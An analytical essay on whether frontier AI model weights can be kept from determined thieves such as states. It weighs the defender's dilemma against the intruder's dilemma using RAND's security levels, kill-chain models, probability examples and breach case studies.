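# Does the attacker's advantage hold for protecting frontier AI model weights?

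## Model weights, their possible thieves and the five security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and what it can do depends on their values. For the most advanced ("frontier") models, the file that stores the weights is terabytes in size. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

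People who work on AI security disagree about whether a company can keep a model's weights from a determined thief, especially a foreign state. One argument, the defender's dilemma, is that the attacker needs to succeed only once while the defender must stop every attempt, so a state that keeps trying will get the weights. The rival argument, the intruder's dilemma, is that a thief must stay hidden at every step of a long operation, while the defender needs to notice only once and act in time. Weighing the two arguments requires first settling what counts as theft, who the thief is and what "secure" means.

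### Why one copy is enough

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra, also a 2023 model, cost Google nearly $200 million. The weights hold the result of that spending on chips, data and research. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND put the price at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. To run stolen weights, a thief needs computers and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculations that use the weights. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

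Stealing the weights also lets the thief get around the maker's protections against misuse, as RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, explained in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The company monitors for misuse on its own service, so it can't monitor a copy that the thief runs elsewhere. The copy still has the refusals that the company trained into the model, but further training can remove them.

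A company cannot recall a stolen model or change it as it would a stolen password. It may not even know about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, as SecurityWeek pointed out. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases, the copy seems to have come from someone to whom the developer had given access. The leaks are therefore poor evidence about break-ins, though they are good evidence that the loss of a model is permanent.

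Rodriguez raised the objection that newer models will soon overtake the stolen one. Nevo answered that how much this matters depends on the kind of harm. In a race for economic advantage, the loss matters less over time, though a thief might still gain years. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

### Distillation and stolen know-how

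A company can lose part of its lead even if no one steals its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. At industrial scale, this takes millions of queries, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of requests, since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of the campaigns, the targeting of restricted capabilities and the breach of the American companies'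 terms of use. Some of the details need care, because the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year.

The campaigns in the advisory used the services that AI companies sell, and none involved a stolen weight file. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote in an April 2026 memo quoted by Asia Times that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Someone who steals the weights has the original model. To counter distillation, the agencies recommend watching for abnormal patterns of use and subtly altering the answers that suspect accounts receive. Securing the weight file would not help. RAND included distillation in its list of threats because its remit covered mimicry as well as copying, but for the dispute between the two dilemmas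 it is clearer to use "weight theft" only for taking an actual copy.

Research know-how can leak too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", its term for new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems markedly better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, whereas a stolen insight can help the thief build many generations of models, provided they also have the necessary chips, data and engineers. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots follow instructions well. A spy who had obtained it before publication could have used it to improve every model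 trained afterwards.

Insights are also harder to contain. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore wrote a separate set of security levels for them, noting that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. So a company could guard its weights perfectly and a rival could still catch up. Weight security can only prevent others from running that company's model at full strength without having to build anything themselves.

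### The steps and routes of an intrusion

An outsider usually has to steal the weights in stages. The intruder first gains access to a machine or account in the organisation, often one with no direct access to the weights, and then moves from system to system until the weights are within reach, which is called lateral movement. The last stage is exfiltration, moving the stolen data out of the defender's systems. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can help at any stage.

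An insider is someone with legitimate access who steals the weights or helps to steal them, whether willing, bribed or coerced. Insiders may be able to skip most of the stages. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world. This makes theft harder, though RAND still lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the threats. A company can keep spare copies of its weights on an air-gapped network, but it can hardly do the same with the copies it uses to serve customers over the internet.

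RAND identified 38 attack vectors for stealing model weights and grouped them into nine categories. Four cover familiar digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access-control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical entry, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public.

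The experts also helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief nearer to the weights. A high score therefore does not mean that a well-defended laboratory will lose its model. RAND also gives reasons to think that its assessment understates the threat. Public evidence comes from operations that somebody detected, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never come to light.

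### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and protection by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Example | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely thwart amateur attempts |
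| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | SL2: likely thwart most opportunistic professional attempts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Criminal hacking group; disgruntled employee | SL3: likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them | Standard operation by a leading state-sponsored group | SL4: likely thwart most such operations |
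| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The scale classifies operations rather than actors. The same intelligence service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wants the weights. Whether a company can stop China therefore depends partly on which class of operation China runs. OC3 is the oddest class because it combines gangs of outsiders with single employees. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defensive measures overlap only partly.

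The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary practice, and SL2 does not address insiders. At SL3 a company cuts the number of people with access to the weights and makes them work through software that is hard to copy from. SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. SL5, which RAND thought in 2024 nobody could yet achieve, keeps all weights not in production use on a completely isolated network. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose everything.

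For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system, a list of the minimum measures that experts expect to be needed. RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Irregular, the security firm whose head, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report, calls them "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and says they "roughly achieve" each level. A company that matches the SL3 list has taken the measures that a panel of specialists thinks should hold off a criminal gang, but it has not shown that they would work.

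The panel's opinion is more reliable for SL1 and SL2, where the experts largely agreed, than for the top two levels. On those levels, which are the ones that matter for theft by states, views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The panel's position there is therefore an average of fundamentally different views.

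### What "secure" means

The definitions of the levels specify the class of attacker, but they don't quantify "likely" or say how long the protection has to last. A usable definition has to base security on how likely the weights are to withstand a given class of attacker, for a stated time and at a stated cost to the defender.

RAND's scores are for a single operation, but RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, so the risk of theft grows over time. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. Protecting the weights costs money and also reduces speed and convenience. Weights that nobody could read would be very safe but useless.

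A calculation Nevo gave Rodriguez shows what happens when these terms are missing. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights in full, and the company is 98% confident that each one won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36% (Nevo says 37%). Are this company's weights secure?

A hobbyist with a few days and $1,000 can't bribe or blackmail anyone, so the 36% hardly matters, and whether the attacker has the advantage depends on passwords and software updates. Against an attacker who can put pressure on staff, the company has a less than even chance of preventing a leak. Nevo gave no time period for the 98%. If it covers one year and the risk stays the same, the chance of getting through three years without a leak is about 5%. Cutting the number of people who can read the weights to ten would raise that chance to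 82% for one year and 55% for three, but the other 40 would have to work through a restricted interface or not at all. RAND's experts disagreed about such a cut. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

So the same company, with the same staff, can be nearly safe or nearly certain to lose its model, depending on the attacker, the period and the sacrifice considered. The percentages deserve little trust. Nobody has measured the 98%, and Nevo considers it generous, doubting that any chief executive could honestly claim it for 50 employees. The calculation also leaves out detection by assuming that every employee who tries to take the weights gets away with them.

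## The defender's dilemma, premise by premise

Nevo's calculation about the 50 employees is one instance of an argument security engineers have made for decades, that attacking a computer system is easier than defending it. The case that nobody can keep frontier weights from a determined state rests largely on the same reasoning.

### Where the saying comes from

Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer, served on a "tiger team", a group of authorised testers who tried to break into computers that their owners thought safe enough for secret data. In *Computer Security* (1979), he reported that the team found serious weaknesses every time, after a few hours or days of work. It judged one system beyond practical repair. Another had the best security design the team had met. Its manufacturer corrected all the reported flaws, but the testers got in again through a flaw the corrections had created.

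The general argument appears in *Computers at Risk* (1991), in a passage reprinted in the National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002). The attacker has to find only one vulnerability, while the security specialist has to develop countermeasures for all of them, so the advantage lies heavily with the attacker "until very late in the mutual evolution of threat and countermeasure". Groš (2021), in *Myths and Misconceptions about Attackers and Attacks*, could find no earlier version and thinks the cryptographer Bruce Schneier probably made it popular. Schneier (1997), in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, left out the qualifier about "very late" and wrote that "the odds favor the attacker". The argument had its present name by 2002, when the programming manual *Writing Secure Code* included a section called "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma".

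After its bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA issued a threat with similar logic, quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." The IRA meant many attempts on one target over time, whereas the 1991 report described many flaws in one system, all open at once. People who cite the defender's dilemma usually conflate the two, though they call for different remedies. A defender deals with many flaws by closing them, and with many attempts by catching the attacker or making each attempt harder to mount.

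Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. A large organisation has many ways in.
2. Any one of them is enough.
3. The defender therefore has to cover all of them.
4. Attempts are cheap, and the attacker can repeat them.
5. The attacker chooses the time and place.

The conclusion is that a determined attacker eventually obtains its target. All five premises contain some truth, but the conclusion relies on a different meaning of the second premise from the one first stated.

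### Many ways in

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, describes the first premise as a race in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). In her version, attacker and defender both hunt for flaws scattered at random through a system, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to patch them. Larger and more complex systems have more flaws, so the defender is less likely to find every one first.

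Groš objects that usable flaws are scarcer than this suggests. Zero-days are hard to find, and one broker has listed prices of several million dollars for some of them. A buyer who has paid that much uses the flaw sparingly, because the first use may reveal it and lead to a patch. Groš also doubts that phishing (tricking staff with fake messages) would be the most common way in if attackers had so many flaws to use.

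That question also counts against Groš, since phishing is itself a way in. Several of RAND's nine categories of attack on weights, including bribery and physical entry, don't depend on software flaws. A shortage of zero-days removes some routes but leaves those that run through people and suppliers. So the first premise holds, though the number of routes is finite and partly under the defender's control. A company can reduce it by letting fewer people and machines near its weights.

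### One way in is enough to get in

Someone who wants to deface a website may need only one flaw. Groš points out that an attacker with a more ambitious goal needs several, and that an intruder who has just arrived doesn't know the network and has to explore it. The National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) similarly says that experience suggests an attacker can get around any single defensive measure, but that an attacker who faces a varied set of hurdles has to get past all of them to reach the goal. The intruder's dilemma starts from this need to overcome several defenses.

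Supporters of the premise can answer that an attacker also has many complete routes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives a formula for this. The chance that one route works is the product of the chances of getting past each layer, so extra layers help the defender. The chance that at least one route works rises with the number of routes, which helps the attacker. If a route has three independent layers and an attacker gets past each one 10% of the time, the route works 0.1% of the time. With 100 such routes, the overall chance is about 9.5%.

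Another of the Alliance's examples is more troubling for defenders. One attack route has a one-in-a-billion chance of working, and a second, through an employee's personal computer, has a chance of about 1 in 2,200. The combined risk is almost exactly that of the second route, because strong defences on the first do nothing to protect the second. The Alliance accepts that its numbers are illustrations, and that the real ones may be impossible to measure even in principle.

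Finding one way in is therefore enough to steal the weights only if some route to them is short. Insiders who can read the whole weights file have the shortest route.

### The arithmetic of many routes

Suppose there are *n* routes and each is open with probability *p*. A given route is then closed with probability 1 − *p*. If the routes are independent, all of them are closed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one is open is

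1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A defender who is 95% reliable on each of 20 routes has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of leaving at least one open. Closing half of the routes completely would still leave a 40% chance. To bring the figure below 5% with all 20 routes in use, the defender would have to cut the chance on each one from 5% to about 0.26%. The defender's dilemma has force because small chances of failure accumulate across routes, which is also why a company can do well on every individual check and still leave a route open.

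The 64% figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all 20 relied on the same login system and were open or closed together, the chance that any were open would be 5%. The 64% is also only the chance that an open route exists, and an attacker still has to find it.

Most importantly, 64% is the chance that there is a way into the company's systems. An intruder who gets in still has to reach the weights and get them out. Suppose an intruder who gets in does this one time in five. If all routes lead to the same inner defences, which either hold or fail, the chance of theft is 64% × 20%, or about 13%. If each route has its own inner defences and the intruder can try every open one, the chance is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Both risks are still uncomfortably high, but they are far below 64%.

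Nevo's example of 50 employees also happens to give about 64% (1 − 0.98^50), but here that is the chance of losing the weights, because each employee can already read them in full. The same formula can therefore give the chance of a foothold or of a completed theft, depending on where the routes end.

Nobody knows the true values of *p*. Slayton asked an organiser of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion takes. Slayton (2017) reports in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* that the organisers didn't count, both because recording attempts would have distracted the people making them and because the exercise seemed to the organisers too artificial to provide good data.

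### Covering every route

The third premise is that the defender has to find and block each route separately. In practice, one measure can block many routes. The Cloud Security Alliance's examples include short login sessions and limits on what can leave the network. Defenders also have complete access to their own systems, as Slayton notes, while attackers see only part of them.

In some areas the defender has a huge advantage. In *Cyber Pioneers Ponder Past as Prologue*, Schneier points out that adding one bit to an encryption key takes the defender almost no effort and doubles the work of anyone trying to guess it. But he had already argued in a 1997 essay that attackers rarely break practical cryptography through the mathematics, because other parts of the system are much easier to break, just as art thieves have got past home security systems by cutting through the wall.

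Setting priorities doesn't remove the problem either. Every company has to put its best defences around the weights and accept more risk elsewhere to some extent, but the Cloud Security Alliance warns that the neglected systems often connect to the well-defended ones. In Schell's experience, repairs can also open new holes, so a defender who covers every route today may no longer do so after the next update.

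The historical record looks bad for defenders. According to an article in The Cipher Brief introducing the work of a task force of 30 security experts, four decades of innovation and tens or hundreds of billions of dollars have given defenders no lasting advantage. Slayton attributes much of this record to bad management and to the simple goals of most attackers. If that is right, the record is strong evidence about the average organisation but weaker evidence about an exceptionally careful one.

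The premise also assumes the defender has to prevent every intrusion. Schneier asked in the same 1997 essay whether a given system must prevent attacks or only detect them. A defender who can catch intruders before they take the weights can leave some routes open, provided those routes are long enough to give the defender time to react.

### Cheap attempts, and the choice of time and place

Some attempts take almost no effort. The Cloud Security Alliance says that one engineer or automated tool can survey thousands of potential targets in seconds. But the public record makes intrusion look easier than it is, because successful intruders rarely reveal their failures, which Slayton argues are part of the cost of an intrusion. An attacker who needs a zero-day, a recruited employee and months of preparation can't repeat the attempt every week.

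This objection matters less for a state than for a criminal gang. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so they can afford many expensive attempts. Whether those attempts are independent of one another is a separate problem. The fourth premise holds best for crude attacks, which good ordinary practice stops anyway, and for states, which can pay for the more expensive ones.

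Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model the fifth premise in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* An army has to guard ten points on a border without knowing where the enemy will attack. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there, and no more than one unit of troops fits at any point. If each side has two units, the defender spreads them out at 0.2 per point, the attacker masses everything at two points, and 1.2 units get through. If each side has five, the defender has 0.5 at every point and nothing gets through, even though the attacker still chooses where to attack.

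So the advantage of surprise depends on gaps in the defence. A thief can choose how to break in, but the company decides where copies of the weights are and how many it keeps. The attacker has a clearer advantage in timing, because they can wait for a newly discovered flaw or a badly configured new system, while the company has to keep its models running for customers every day.

### More chances, lower costs and better results

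People who say the attacker has the advantage may mean any of three things, none of which follows from the others: that the attacker has more chances to succeed, that attacking costs less than defending, or that the attacker can expect to gain more than the attack costs.

The many-routes formula supports only the claim about chances. The usual measure for the claim about cost is the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that costs $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. Assessing the claim about results also requires knowing the value of what the attacker is trying to steal.

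In the example above, the chance of theft was 13%. If the operation costs $10 million and the thief values the weights at $200 million, roughly what Gemini Ultra cost to train, the expected gain is about $26 million, or $16 million after costs. The operation is worth trying even though it will probably fail. The defender can make theft a bad investment without stopping every attempt, because the operation loses money on average once the chance of theft falls below 5%. But if a government values the weights at $1 billion, for military or political reasons, the threshold falls to 1%, and a defence just strong enough to deter a commercial rival won't deter the state.

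Slayton's main contribution was to insist on this broader accounting. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the journal article behind the policy brief, defines the balance by the value of an operation as well as its cost to each side. Slayton also argues that the costs depend on how complex each side's goal is and how well each organisation manages complex systems, so technology alone doesn't determine the balance. An attacker can therefore have the advantage over one company and not over another that runs the same software.

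The test case was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Slayton estimated that it cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, and that it delayed the programme by less than three months. The greatest expense was intelligence, because much of the knowledge needed to disrupt the machinery was not stored on any computer. Both sides appeared to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so these costs probably mattered little to either.

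Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier and thought public breaches and war games could supply proper probabilities. Slayton replied that influential cases deserve study even if they are unusual, that many breaches never become public, and that even the well-documented Stuxnet case allowed only order-of-magnitude estimates.

There is a more specific reason not to rely on Stuxnet when assessing the security of model weights. Slayton argues that the attacker's advantage shrinks when the goal is a precise physical effect, and that breaking into information networks is comparatively easy and cheap. Weights are information. A thief needs to know where they are and how to get them out, which takes more than breaking in, but doesn't need to understand centrifuges. Stuxnet's high cost should therefore give an AI company little reassurance.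 The value of the target still matters as it did with Stuxnet, because a state that wants the weights badly enough will spend more than the defender does.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that doubling both the attacker's and the defender's budgets can change the outcome, which would not happen if the cost ratio were fixed. In their model of zero-days, a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and patches *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

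If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, meaning flaws the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and reaches zero when the defender finds all ten. Extra spending by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, but later helps the defender as fewer flaws remain to be fixed.

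This result is less encouraging for rich defenders than it looks, because the model counts flaws and the defender's dilemma is about whether there is at least one. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw also peaks, at 99.6%, when each side has found five of the ten, but it falls much more slowly after that. It is still 90% when each has found nine, because the attacker has probably found the one flaw that the defender missed. It drops to zero only when the defender has found all ten. The qualifier in the 1991 report, that the attacker's advantage lasts "until very late", is a fair description of the model.

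Garfinkel and Dafoe set out the conditions under which a real defender can get that far. Full coverage of a route has to stop attacks on it, the defender has to be able to fully cover every route, and closing all the routes has to stop the whole attack. Their fourth condition, that there are gaps to exploit at lower spending, explains the attacker's early advantage. The second condition is the doubtful one, because the simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, whereas AI companies change their software constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence could ever reach saturation, because interceptors would get in each other's way. In that case, more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

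The paper also leaves social engineering for future research. Its model ends when the attacker has a usable flaw, so it can't establish how hard it is to get from that flaw to the weights.

Later work has not produced agreement. *Core Collapse* holds that the mathematics favours attackers today but may eventually favour defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars tend to think attackers have the advantage but have not reached a consensus. Groš objects to most of the popular argument but still concedes that attackers have the advantage.

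### The version to test

Only a narrower version of the saying holds. An attacker who can pay for many attempts will probably get into some part of a large company's systems, and will keep that advantage until the defender has closed nearly every route. Such an attacker will probably also get the weights if some route reaches them without crossing a strong inner defence, or if the defender can't notice and stop an intruder in time. A state may keep trying at odds that would put off a thief who only wanted money.

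If this is right, breach records and authorised tests should show that intruders often get in, even at well-run organisations, but that how often they reach a protected target depends heavily on the defences inside. If the stronger claim is right, and a persistent state attacker always wins, good inner defences should only delay the loss.

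## The intruder's dilemma, the kill chain and when many controls add up

People who argue for the defender's side accept that intruders often get in, but say that every step between the first foothold and the theft gives the defender another chance to notice them.

### Noticing once

The intruder's dilemma got its name in a dispute on Daily Dave, a mailing list for security specialists. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) argues that the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start responding. This counters the familiar claim that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise the whole organisation. Even a single compromised computer holds several kinds of evidence, and the evidence grows as the intruder moves to more machines, so larger intrusions are more likely to be noticed.

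This claim is fairly modest, because detection only starts a response, which may fail or come too late. Detection also depends on how much the defender can see, and Bejtlich noted that the security team often has no say in this because it doesn't own the computers. He also granted that in most organisations an intruder with one foothold soon controls the rest.

Five years later, in a post to the same list titled *APT*, Lindh (2014) accepted that much of what Bejtlich recommended was possible but thought few companies could do it. Lindh wrote that most companies run security products on default settings, and that a defender looks at the console between meetings, if ever. Lindh was questioning how many organisations meet the dilemma's conditions, not its logic. A company with frontier weights to protect can at least afford the staff and equipment that Lindh's typical company lacks.

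In *Five Lies and a Truth* (2021), David Bianco, then a security engineer at the American retailer Target, renamed the idea the "attacker's dilemma". He argued that the defender's dilemma describes only the point of entry, a small part of the whole operation. According to Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection*, which of the two sayings holds depends on the company's goal. If the company aims only to keep everyone out, the defender's dilemma holds. If it aims to detect and contain intruders, they have to get past hurdles on the way in, inside and on the way out, though the post says almost nobody gets automated alerting to work that well without enormous expense.

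### The seven stages of the kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, gave the argument a structure. All three worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin and were concerned with "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for well-funded intruders who pursue their targets for years. They took the phrase "kill chain" from American military doctrine on finding and striking targets, and divided an intrusion into seven stages:

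1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches the target.
2. Weaponization: the intruder prepares a malicious file.
3. Delivery: the intruder gets the file to the target.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs on a machine there.
5. Installation: the intruder sets up a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the foothold connects to the intruder, who can now direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, typically exfiltration.

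An intruder has to complete every stage of the kill chain, so one successful countermeasure at any stage stops the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that such intruders "have no inherent advantage over defenders".

Their other main idea is that repeated attempts can hurt the attacker. Building new tools and infrastructure for each attempt is expensive, so intruders reuse them. A defender who studies every attempt, including the failed ones, can recognise the next one by what it shares with earlier ones.

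Their example is three attempted intrusions at Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first two came a day apart, and the company's defenders detected and blocked both. The third came almost three weeks later and used a zero-day, which the software's maker acknowledged ten days afterwards and patched in May. The defenders still stopped the third attempt, because parts of it matched the earlier two. None of the attempts reached the seventh stage, and the company lost nothing to them.

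The case is good evidence that a zero-day doesn't guarantee success. It can't show how often defenders win, because Lockheed Martin chose a success to write about and couldn't have written about campaigns it never noticed. The overlap that exposed the third attempt was also small by the paper's own account. Hutchins and colleagues also make the defenders' advantage conditional on introducing countermeasures faster than the intruders adapt.

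The seven stages fit the theft of weights only roughly. Much of the first two stages happens outside the defender's network, although Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* argues that defenders can detect an intruder in every phase but one. An insider starts close to the seventh stage. That stage also combines exploring the network, moving through it, collecting the data and getting it out, which is most of what a weight thief has to do. Later models split it up. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) describes one by Paul Pols with 18 stages, some of which an intruder may skip or repeat.

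### A catalogue of observed behaviour

Defenders need more than a list of stages to know what to look for. The usual reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, explain that it sorts the known behaviour of intruders into "tactics", which are short-term aims such as moving to another machine, and "techniques", the ways of achieving them. ATT&CK grew out of exercises on a heavily monitored part of MITRE's own network, where researchers assumed that an intruder was already inside and measured how well they could detect documented behaviour. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE says that users in 226 countries and territories now contribute observations.

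The catalogue makes the intruder's dilemma testable. A company can have its red team imitate a particular group's recorded behaviour, then note which actions its sensors detect and at which stages they detect nothing.

However, Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and call coverage of every technique unrealistic. Many of the techniques are things that honest employees routinely do, such as logging in with a valid account or checking a computer's network settings, so it makes sense to record them but not to raise an alarm each time. ATT&CK also includes only behaviour that somebody has observed, and according to RAND, few OC5 operations come to light. A good result against ATT&CK is therefore better evidence of protection against criminal gangs and standard state operations than against OC5 operations.

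### The arithmetic of stages

Suppose an operation has *k* stages, and at each one the defender independently catches and stops the intruder with probability *d*. The intruder survives one stage with probability 1 − *d* and all of them with probability

(1 − *d*)^*k*.

With eight stages and a 25% chance of detection at each, the intruder gets through 0.75^8, or about 10%, of the time. If the chance of detection at each stage is only 10%, the intruder gets through about 43% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, like all the probabilities in the rest of this section, because nobody has measured them at an AI company.

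Here small chances of detection accumulate against the intruder, just as small chances of failure accumulate against the defender in the many-routes formula. Eight sensors in a row that each miss three intruders out of four would stop 90% of them, provided the formula's assumptions hold, even though any one of those sensors would look useless in a test.

One of those assumptions is the number of stages, which is partly a matter of taste. With a 25% chance of detection at each stage, an intruder gets through Lockheed Martin's seven stages 13% of the time and Pols's 18 stages 0.6% of the time, yet the two lists can describe the same intrusion. Dividing an intrusion into more stages doesn't give the defender more chances to detect it, so the formula should count only the separate occasions on which the defender has a real chance of catching the intruder. An employee who can already read the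 weights may face only two such occasions, and would then have a 56% chance of escaping detection.

The defender also can't raise *d* at will. *PARD-SSM* (2026) points out that each phase of an intrusion may look like legitimate use when a detector examines it alone. A detector set to avoid false alarms raises the alarm only when the attack is well advanced, but making it more sensitive overwhelms its operators with false alarms. If a company's systems record a million events a day and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, the security team gets 1,000 false alarms a day. Looking for connections between phases helps, because actions that look innocent individually may be suspicious as a sequence.

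Decoys are another way around the problem. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake file or log in to a fake server, so an alert from one is rarely a false alarm. The Cloud Security Alliance calculates that decoys do little to slow a search. If one target in five is fake, an intruder choosing at random needs 1.25 tries on average to find a real one. The benefit comes from the alert and from the time an intruder spends checking which targets are real.

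### One failure that defeats every control

The formula multiplies the chances of surviving each stage, which assumes that the stages are independent. In a real company, most of the sensors may share the same administrators, login system and alert console. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several controls at once. The Cloud Security Alliance gives as examples an unknown flaw that gets an attacker past several layers and a stolen administrator's account that can switch them off.

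If there is a 30% chance that something of this kind defeats all eight sensors, the intruder gets through with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 37%, instead of 10%.

Better sensors barely help in this situation. Doubling the detection rate to 50% per stage would cut the risk only from 37% to 30.3%, and no number of extra stages could bring it below 30%. Reducing the chance of a shared failure from 30% to 5%, with the same sensors, would cut the risk to 14.5%. The Alliance thinks the multiplication "mostly holds" despite shared failures. That seems too optimistic for a company facing a state, since the shared failure accounts for about four-fifths of the risk in this example.

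Independence can also fail because some intruders are better than others at every stage. Suppose half of them face a 40% chance of detection at each stage and the more skilled half face 10%. The average is still 25%, but 22% of intruders get through all eight stages, more than twice the 10% that the formula gives using the average. Nearly all of those who succeed are from the skilled half. A company that measures its detection rate mainly on ordinary criminals will therefore underestimate the risk from a state.

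This is why RAND asks for independent layers, not just many layers. Independent layers need separate administrators and records that an intruder can't reach. Schneier (2016), in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, comments on a talk by Rob Joyce, who then led the hacking unit of America's National Security Agency (NSA). He passes on Nicholas Weaver's observation that one-way monitoring causes trouble for intruders like Joyce's unit. The monitoring system receives data from the network but sends nothing back, so defenders can check the record later to find out what happened. It can preserve the evidence after other controls have failed, but someone still has to review that evidence in time.

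### The race between the alert and the theft

The arithmetic so far assumes that detecting intruders also stops them. The security company Dragos, which shares Bianco's view of the attacker's position, adds that the defender has to detect the activity before the final stage, whether theft, disruption or destruction.

Bianco's then employer had supplied the standard example of what happens otherwise, the 2013 theft of customer data from Target. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, used press reports and published technical analyses to match the events to the seven stages. The intruders entered on 12 November, using a supplier's access. Target's security software reportedly raised alarms around 28 November and again on 30 November. The data began to leave the company on 2 December. Target's executives said they learned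 of the breach on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted them, and the company removed most of the malicious software three days later. By then it had lost the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

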